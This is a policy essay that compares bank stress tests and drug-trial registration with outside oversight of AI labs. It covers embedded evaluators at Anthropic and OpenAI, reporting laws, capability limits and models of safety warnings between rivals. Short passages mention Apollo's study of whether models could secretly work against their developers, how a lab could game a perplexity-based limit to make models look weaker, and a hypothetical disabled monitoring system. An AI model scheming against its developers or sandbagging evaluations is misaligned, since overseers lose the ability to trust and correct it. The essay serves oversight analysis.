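Banks and drug companies used to decide for themselves how much bad news outsiders would hear. Authorities took away that control over information, much as making central banks independent took a decision away from the people tempted to misuse it. In 2009 American bank supervisors published their own estimates of what each large bank could lose. Since 2000, public registries have recorded medical researchers' planned measurements before the results are published.

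### The American stress test of 2009

By early 2009 investors knew that American banks would lose heavily on mortgages, but not how much each bank would lose or what the government would do if one ran short of capital. Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs a bank's losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. Investors could learn little from a bank's own assurance that it was sound, because a failing bank would have said the same. On 10 February the Treasury announced a test of the 19 largest banks, which held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. Every bank with more than $100 billion in assets had to take part, according to the Federal Reserve's *Board publishes white paper on process and methodologies* (2009).

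The supervisors wrote two scenarios for 2009 and 2010 and applied them to every bank. One followed the consensus forecast, and the other assumed a deeper and longer recession. Each bank then estimated its own losses, starting from ranges the supervisors supplied. In the worse scenario, the ranges were 7 to 8.5% of first mortgages and 18 to 20% of credit card loans, and a bank needed evidence to depart from them. The supervisors collected detailed data on the loans, checked the banks' figures against their own models and set the final estimates. They put losses in the worse scenario at $599 billion (Federal Reserve, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, 2009). Banks would lose 9.1% of their loans in two years, more than in the worst years of the 1930s.

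The supervisors then worked out whether each bank would have enough capital left at the end of 2010. The most important requirement was common equity, or ordinary shareholders' money, of at least 4% of the bank's risk-weighted assets. For example, a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and $6 billion of common equity might lose $9 billion and earn $5 billion in the worse scenario. It would end with $2 billion of common equity, so it would have to raise another $2 billion now to meet the $4 billion requirement.

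Supervisors normally keep such findings secret, but on 7 May they published them bank by bank. Nine banks had enough capital. The other ten had been short by a combined $185 billion at the end of 2008, but had since reduced the gap to $74.6 billion by selling assets, restructuring their capital and earning more than the scenario assumed. They had until 8 June to get a plan for closing the gap approved, and until 9 November to carry it out. The U.S. Treasury also required them to review their managers and boards by 8 June, and promised capital to any bank that could not raise it from investors.

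Nine of the ten firms met the deadline. The Federal Reserve (2009) reported that the ten had issued $39 billion of new shares and similar securities, converted $23 billion of preferred shares into common equity and gained $9 billion by selling businesses and assets. GMAC, a car-loan company, missed the deadline and got $3.79 billion from the Treasury, according to FI Magazine's *GMAC Financial Services Announces Capital and Strategic Actions*. That money came from a fund for the car industry. The Treasury closed the programme it had created for the stress test without making any investments, according to its *SCAP and CAP*.

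Ong and Pazarbasioglu (2014), in *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing*, report that American financial shares fell by about 14% in the period before the stress test results and rose by almost 20% in the six months after, and that daily price swings shrank by more than half. But the whole stock market had been recovering since March, so the test cannot explain all of the rise.

### European banks that passed and then failed

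In July 2010 European supervisors published a test of 91 banks. Seven fell short, by €3.5 billion in total, according to the BIS's *EU bank stress tests*. The Irish Times' *AIB and Bank of Ireland pass EU-wide stress tests* reported that analysts had expected a shortfall of up to €90 billion. Euromoney's *European banking* mocked anyone who felt reassured by the results. Ireland's two biggest banks passed, but by late November both were waiting for a bailout (Mail & Guardian, *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank’s stress test*, 2010).

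In 2010, investors most feared that a European government would default on its debt. But that year's European stress test marked down only the government bonds that banks held for trading. Banks held far more government bonds outside their trading accounts, and the test left those at full value, as the Reserve Bank of Australia points out in *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011). National supervisors also defined capital differently, so a pass in one country did not mean the same as a pass in another.

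A new EU agency, the European Banking Authority (EBA), ran the next test in 2011. The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU bodies, later examined how the EBA ran it. The banks calculated their own results, and national supervisors checked them first. Fifteen people at the EBA then had to check data from 91 banks during the four-month exercise, without direct access to the banks. One bank refused to let the agency publish its results. Nobody checked whether the banks' loans were worth what the banks claimed.

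Eight banks fell short, by €2.5 billion in total. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia ranked 13th of the 91. Less than 12 weeks later it was close to collapse, and three governments agreed to restructure it and guarantee up to €90 billion of its funding. Spain's Bankia passed with a projected capital ratio of 5.4%, against a pass mark of 5%. The Spanish government nationalised it in May 2012. That month the bank also asked for €19 billion and restated its 2011 profit of €309 million as a loss of €4.3 billion. The EBA's chairman, Andrea Enria, had already conceded that "we did not manage to reassure markets", according to City AM's *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt*.

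| | United States, 2009 | Europe, 2010 | Europe, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks tested | 19 | 91 | 91 |
| Who settled the loss estimates | Federal supervisors | Banks and national supervisors | Banks, with checks by national supervisors and the EBA |
| Gap between the bad scenario and the forecast for growth | 1 standard deviation | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Banks found short | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Total shortfall | $74.6 billion | €3.5 billion | €2.5 billion |
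| Public capital promised beforehand | Yes | No common European fund | No common European fund |

The third row, from Ong and Pazarbasioglu, is surprising because investors believed the test that assumed the mildest recession. American critics complained that its adverse scenario was too mild, and unemployment in 2009 averaged 9.3%, higher than the 8.9% it assumed. But GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), a review by Congress's auditors, found that the banks' losses that year were generally less than half the two-year estimate. The American supervisors had assumed heavy losses on the mortgages that worried investors, whereas the Europeans had largely left out the government bonds.

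European supervisors may also have had reasons to hide bad results. If they failed a bank, they had to ask a national government for the rescue money, and if they modelled a default by that government, they would have cast doubt on it. Having supervisors publish the results instead of banks achieves little if the supervisors want the same result as the banks.

### How much of the success came from money

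*Runs versus Lemons* (Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon, 2017) offers a reason why governments with little money run soft stress tests. If nobody knows which banks are weak, investors may refuse to lend to any. Naming the weak ones restores lending to the others, but it may cause a run, in which depositors and other short-term lenders all withdraw their money at once.

In a hypothetical country, a frozen credit market costs the economy 100. Publishing candid stress-test results would end the freeze but cause bank runs, which would cost 40 if few banks turned out to be weak and 200 if many did. At even odds, the runs would cost 120 on average, more than the freeze, so the government prefers to reveal little. If it could afford to guarantee the weak banks' debts, it might reduce those costs to 10 and 80, an average of 45, and would publish everything.

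In their model, a government with strong finances can end up spending less than a poorer one, because candid stress-test results may revive private lending without the subsidies that the poorer government has to pay. The Treasury's unused programme fits this prediction, though the Treasury had put $216 billion into the same 19 banks before the test.

Share prices help separate the effect of the information from that of the money. *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity* (Morgan, 2011) compares the ten banks that turned out to be short of capital with the other nine. Shares in the ten had fallen behind well before the Treasury announced the test, so investors had largely guessed which banks were weak. Those shares gained on the others in late February, when the Treasury published the terms on which it would provide capital and Fed chairman Ben Bernanke told Congress that the government would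 not use the results to nationalise banks. There were no results yet, so this gain must have come from the news about money and nationalisation.

Shares of the ten banks that needed capital rose again when supervisors published the results in May. This at first surprised Morgan and his co-authors, but investors had probably expected larger capital gaps. After adjusting for those expectations, the researchers found that banks with larger gaps had significantly worse returns, so investors were learning something from the results. However, the Treasury had promised to provide capital months earlier, so the study cannot show how investors would have reacted to the same results without that promise.

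Spain came closer to trying that in June 2012, when consultants published an estimate of how much capital Spanish banks needed, with no details of where the money would come from. Investors remained unconvinced. Ong and Pazarbasioglu find that confidence improved only in July, when Spain signed a funding agreement with other euro countries. In Ireland, outside consultants supplied the loss forecasts for a new test in March 2011. Ong and Pazarbasioglu date the turning point there to September 2011, when the International Monetary Fund reported that the repair of the banks was largely on schedule. Irish financial shares then rose by almost 80% in six months, from a very low base. The European Central Bank was also lending banks large sums by then, and in August 2012 it announced a plan to support government bonds, so each recovery had several possible causes.

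This evidence suggests that the American test needed both published numbers and government money. Investors used the numbers, but a government without the money to support banks would probably have been afraid to publish them. Disclosure may need less financial backing in calmer times. Guerrieri and Modugno (2021) found that investors value later American stress tests partly for what they reveal about banks' resilience, not only for clues about future dividends.

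### Missing trials and convenient outcomes

A drug company can make doctors think too highly of a drug without lying, by running ten trials and publishing only the three that went well. Erick Turner and colleagues measured this effect in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), using records that companies had to give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA considered 38 of 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 others, 22 never appeared in a journal and 11 appeared in a form that, in the researchers' view, made the drug look effective. A doctor who relied on journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, compared with 51% by the FDA's assessment.

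Doctors now discount drug trials funded by companies. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American doctors summaries of trials of fictional drugs and randomly varied the stated funder. The doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug when the funder was a company than when it was a public agency, even if the trial was rigorous. Hidden trials are only one possible reason for this distrust, which affects honest companies as well as dishonest ones.

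Researchers can also mislead readers about a trial they do publish, by measuring many things and emphasizing the best result. A useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit on any one measure. If a trial has 20 unrelated measures, the chance that at least one shows such a benefit is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Measures in real trials tend to be correlated, which lowers the chance, but it is still well above 2.5%.

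Registration addresses both problems. Researchers enter a trial in a public database, ideally before it begins, and name its primary outcome, the measure by which they will judge the treatment. The largest registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 (Gresham, Meinert and colleagues, 2022, *Update on the clinical trial landscape*). In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish new trials only if researchers had registered them before enrolling patients. Because outsiders know that a registered trial exists, they can ask what became of it if no results appear, and can treat the missing results as bad news. They can also compare the outcome in a published article with the one in the registry.

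### From 17 in 30 to 2 in 25

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

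The best evidence that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had still been free to choose their outcome at the end, about half of the later trials could have claimed success, close to the earlier 57%.

Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations for the fall. Benefits might have been harder to show if later trials compared drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, but 64% of them used placebos, about the same share as before. Companies gave money or free drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, but their influence should have made the results look better. Journals' preference for positive results can't explain the fall either, because it would hide failures, and nearly all trials of this size are published anyway.

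Later trials also relied less on signs such as blood pressure or narrowed arteries, which a drug can improve without preventing a heart attack. In Kaplan and Irvin's list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials judged treatments by such signs, compared with four of the 25 later ones. This made the later tests stricter, but it does not account for the fall in positive results. Among trials that measured deaths, heart attacks or other illness, seven of the 14 earlier ones found a benefit, compared with one of the 21 later ones.

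Better medical care is harder to rule out as a cause of the fall. If patients in the comparison group already receive good treatment, a new drug has less illness left to prevent, and Kaplan and Irvin accept that this may explain part of the change. The institute also became much more involved in designing and running trials, and may have chosen to test treatments whose value was more uncertain.

Of the 25 later trials, 18 had started before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov launched, so their researchers could have registered an outcome there before publication but not before the trial began. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones, so the study cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Registration probably caused some of the fall, but nobody can tell from these trials how much. The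 trials were also publicly funded, whereas people are most suspicious of trials that companies run on their own products.

### Trials that still go unreported

Registration spread slowly. *Registration of published randomized trials*, a review of earlier studies, estimates that the share of published trials that were registered rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. Researchers also don't always keep to the plan they registered. Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading journals against their original plans and found that only nine had reported their outcomes properly.

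A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results, usually within a year of taking the main measurements, and allows fines of up to $10,000 a day. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito et al., 2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 64% of them, including 41% on time. Companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors.

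The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law on reporting trial results. It had not fined anyone by then, so a sponsor with an embarrassing result could reasonably expect to get away with hiding it.

### Common measures, compulsion and consequences

Investors could compare the 19 American banks because supervisors had tested them all against the same recession scenario and held them to the same capital requirement. European supervisors also used a common scenario in 2010, but they defined capital in different ways, so the results weren't comparable. Drug-trial registration only holds each trial to a measure named beforehand. Rival companies can still choose different measures for similar drugs, and each company still collects its own data.

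Someone also needs the power to compel reluctant institutions to take part. The American supervisors could demand loan records from every large bank, so a weak one could not stay out of the test. The European Court of Auditors found in *EU-wide stress tests for banks* (2019) that the 2018 European test still left out some risky banks. Journal editors have power only over researchers who want to publish, so they cannot compel a company that would rather leave a trial unpublished. An AI lab that decides which of its safety tests to report is similarly free to withhold results.

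Bad results also need to have consequences. The ten American banks had six months to raise their capital. European supervisors copied this in late 2011, when the EBA told large banks to raise their capital to 9% of risk-weighted assets by June 2012. The banks strengthened their capital by more than €200 billion, and the European Court of Auditors credits the exercise with helping to restore confidence, which the 2011 stress test had failed to do.

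News that a bank is weak can cause it to fail, so a government has to be ready to rescue weak banks before it publishes stress test results. The American stress test had a public fund for this purpose. Drug trials don't need one, because publishing a failed trial doesn't make the drug work any worse, and patients can switch to something better. The company does lose sales, so it takes a credible threat of a fine to make it publish.

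## Outside evaluators and reporting laws for AI labs

The outsiders who now work inside AI labs are there because the labs invited them, unlike the bank supervisors of 2009. In September 2026, Amodei and Altman each promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees. Their companies also signed a White House accord in which they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

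### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving six people from METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants the public to be able to hold it to account, but that some of the relevant information would help criminals or competitors. METR therefore sees the evidence and publishes its conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

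*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. METR's team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

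Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, but a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't dismiss them. In September, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR would have. METR had also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some lab employees.

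METR's social ties to Anthropic did not stop it from criticizing the company in public, at least on a point where it agreed with the conclusion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and wrote that the evidence did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence.

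For its next assessment, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and they held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised the evaluators.

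METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to avoid helping other developers speed up. Work on the assessment began two months before Anthropic announced the narrow redaction categories, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report.

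Readers still learned how large a speedup Anthropic estimated, which they could not have found in any public document. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the same report, which METR had read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording fits a speedup of 1.2 as well as it fits 1.97, and outsiders had no way of knowing which Anthropic meant.

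METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a separate task. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's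 work looks a lot like contract work.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives detailed terms for Transluce's study of OpenAI's alignment tests. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each member of staff |
| Payment | None for the autumn assessment, apart from free model use | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and desks |
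| Access | About the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors | A handful of models, selected tests and past records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| What the lab can keep out of print | Narrow categories fixed in advance, under the October terms | Any non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the evaluator can reveal about limits | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether this or any redaction affected its conclusions |
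| How it ends | Amodei promised "ongoing" access, which Anthropic could withdraw | After six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Transluce can take a dispute to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings.

Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, and Apollo finds no record of it. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined, but not what the engineer said.

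Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of the pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning Altman's promise.

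By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed in public about the scope of the assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted all of it "to be one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026).

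Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right, but a named person told them about the problem within three weeks. The public waited much longer to learn, from anonymous sources, that OpenAI's Superalignment team had not received the computing power it was promised. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work, and that right may prove as valuable as its access.

### What the laws require

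California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under this law and its public summary under the EU's code of practice. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

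The law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, or about whether they follow their own frameworks. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and breaking the framework carries the same maximum. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A lab could therefore be liable for inventing a danger to impress investors, as well as for hiding one, but not for a reasonable, good-faith mistake in reading its tests.

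This law still lets a lab rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have dropped its promise to pause without breaking the law, provided it published its reasons.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act, she announced that the state's attorney general could sue over false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 imposes similar duties from the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual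 independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A lab can stop inviting an outside evaluator after an unfavorable report, but it will not be able to opt out of these audits.

The EU has gone further, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and restrict their sale. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving it incorrect or misleading information. The penalty for false information protects the Commission more than the public, because much of what companies tell it stays confidential.

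California's definition of a frontier model, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, may already be out of date. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer. Anthropic still has its general duties under the law, but the duty to publish a report on each new frontier model may not apply to some of the most capable ones.

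### Limits on capability

Altman and Brockman's proposal of 30 November would restrict what labs build as well as what they disclose. Labs would agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise it only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

Kaplan objected, in the post that published Anthropic's own figures, that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. The last two objections arise because turning the score into a limit would give labs a reason to make their models look weaker. A lab that had reached the permitted score could stop pretraining and put its remaining compute into reinforcement learning, which makes a model better at tasks without improving the score.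 It could also leave some code out of the training data so that the model scored worse on a test made of code.

Kaplan offered to work with other labs on measurement, and he objects more to the measure than to pacing itself. Someone would have to apply any measure inside each lab. In his September essay, Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step" for verifying such commitments, and it is hard to see how a capability limit could work without them.

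### What a lab would lose by backing out

CSET's four kinds of costly signal are tying hands, sunk costs, installment costs and reducible costs. They differ greatly in how strongly they commit a lab to doing what it says.

The September pledge made it harder for Altman to back out, because people could compare it with what OpenAI later did. When they made that comparison, OpenAI received some critical coverage but went ahead on its own terms. Anthropic would probably suffer more reputational damage for expelling METR, because it praised the arrangement so publicly, but it would face no other penalty. The proposed capability limit doesn't constrain any lab yet, because it doesn't specify a level that a lab could exceed.

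Anthropic has already put staff time into METR's visit and shown METR confidential data. This is some evidence that Anthropic meant its promise in October, but it gives the company no reason to keep the promise next year, because breaking it wouldn't recover the time or undo the disclosure.

METR's continuing presence is an installment cost, meaning that Anthropic bears it for as long as the evaluators stay. Ending the arrangement would save Anthropic the trouble, but it is deterred by what people would infer from METR's departure. The end of an OpenAI pilot is less noticeable because pilots end on schedule, and OpenAI can quietly let one lapse without breaking an agreement.

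Goodfire's work with OpenAI is closest to a reducible cost, an expense that the lab can earn back. OpenAI gets help debugging its training and would lose that help if it withdrew, so it is likely to keep the arrangement. But a lab with no interest in public accountability would keep it for the same reason.

The laws add fines, but California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which a lab with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten and a half minutes. If a false statement were worth $100 million to the lab, that fine would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught. A fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.5 billion, enough to deter the lab if the chance of paying the full amount were above about 7%. American law may still deter lying through shareholder lawsuits and the embarrassment of losing in court.

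Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, give two reasons why such penalties may become less effective as AI improves. They write about whether rival countries could trust the United States with very powerful AI, but both reasons apply to companies. The first is a power shift. A penalty that looks large now may look trivial to someone about to gain far more wealth or power. The $1.5 billion fine would not stop a lab that expected to make $1 trillion by lying. The second is a type shift, in which the speaker's character changes. In the standard models, signals show what a speaker is like today, but a lab can replace its leaders, and its present leaders may want different things once they are close to dominance.

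### When rivals hear the warning

The evidence that would convince the public may also help competitors, and Anthropic redacted METR's report for this reason. Two theoretical papers analyse what happens when one lab's warning reaches another lab.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* considers two competing labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. A lab that acts alone may fall behind in the race, so both wait for too high a level of risk before acting, and even a compelling warning fails to produce joint action. A lab can also disclose evidence selectively to make a danger look worse. Its rival expects this, so it discounts the warning unless it is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

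An invented example shows how much selection matters. Suppose a test gives an alarming result 30% of the time if a danger is real and 10% of the time if it is not, and the rival initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. If a lab runs three tests and all three are alarming, the rival's estimate should rise to 75%. But if the lab ran 20 tests and would publish three alarming results whenever it got at least three, the estimate should rise only to about 25%, because even a harmless model would produce at least three about a third of the time. The published results are genuine in both cases, so the rival also needs to know how many other tests the lab ran, just as doctors need to know about a drug company's unpublished trials.

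Ding (2026) argues in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that even a verified warning may lead a rival to speed up its own research if the rival thinks it can still catch up. Ding assumes that the warning comes with proof, so the rival fully believes in the danger. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the warning also suggests that the lab is ahead. Ding mentions that OpenAI began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

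In Ding's model, a lab that has found a danger can publish a warning or stay silent. Publishing benefits the lab mainly because defenders can then prevent an accident that would hurt it too. Publishing also has a drawback that varies from case to case, and the lab loses more if its rival speeds up, especially if the lab is far ahead. The rival would keep to its planned pace if it received no news. It has less reason to rush if it sees proof of danger, but more reason if it believes the other lab is advanced.

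Suppose 600 of 1,000 dangerous findings occur in advanced labs and 400 in less advanced ones. The rival gains from speeding up only if at least half of the warnings come from advanced labs. A lab gains 4 from a warning but loses between 0 and 20 preparing it, with every value in that range equally likely. If the rival speeds up, an advanced lab loses 4 and a less advanced one loses 2.

If the rival always sped up, advanced labs would gain nothing from warning and would keep quiet. The warnings would then come only from less advanced labs, which are not worth chasing. If the rival never sped up, both kinds of lab would warn equally often, 60% of warnings would come from advanced labs, and the rival would want to chase them. In the stable outcome, the rival speeds up after half of the warnings. An advanced lab then warns only if preparation costs less than 2, which happens 10% of the time,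 and a less advanced lab warns only if it costs less than 3, which happens 15% of the time. Each group issues 60 warnings, so the rival is indifferent between speeding up and not, and it speeds up after 60 of the 120 warnings.

Suppose a government adds a reward of 2 for each warning. Warnings rise from 120 to 180, still split equally between the two groups, but the rival now speeds up after three-quarters of them, or 135 times. An official who counted the warnings and checked their accuracy would think the policy had worked and miss that the race had accelerated.

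Whether the extra warnings are worth it depends on which of the two effects is larger. Ding shows that if a lab warns only to reduce its own risk from a shared accident, voluntary warnings make everyone safer on average despite the chase, because the lab would not issue them otherwise. If outsiders also reward the lab for warning, it may warn even when doing so does not make everyone safer on average.

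Ding finds that a confidential channel alongside public warnings can sharply reduce how often a rival speeds up to chase the leader. Some advanced labs use the channel instead of warning publicly, so each public warning gives the rival less reason to speed up. The result depends on the rival still being able to catch up. If the leader were out of reach, news of its progress would discourage the rival. Ding also leaves out direct evidence of ability, whereas Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos included benchmark results that competitors could read.

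The two papers have conflicting implications for how much evidence a lab should share with a rival. The rival may need to come close to checking the evidence before it believes a warning, but it may learn how to catch up from evidence that detailed. An evaluator that both labs trusted could ease this problem. METR has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and if both allowed it, METR could tell one that the other's warning was sound without passing on the evidence.

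A confidential warning may help defenders fix a flaw, but it can't persuade voters or most legislators that a danger exists, because they won't see it. If the lab later says it warned others privately, people have to take its word. Labs could partly solve this with the cryptographic hashes that Anthropic used for its reports of software flaws. Each lab could publish a hash of its confidential risk report every month, whatever the report contained. Rivals would learn nothing from the hash, and the lab could prove years later what it had written at the time. The public still wouldn't know whether there was cause for worry until the lab released the report.
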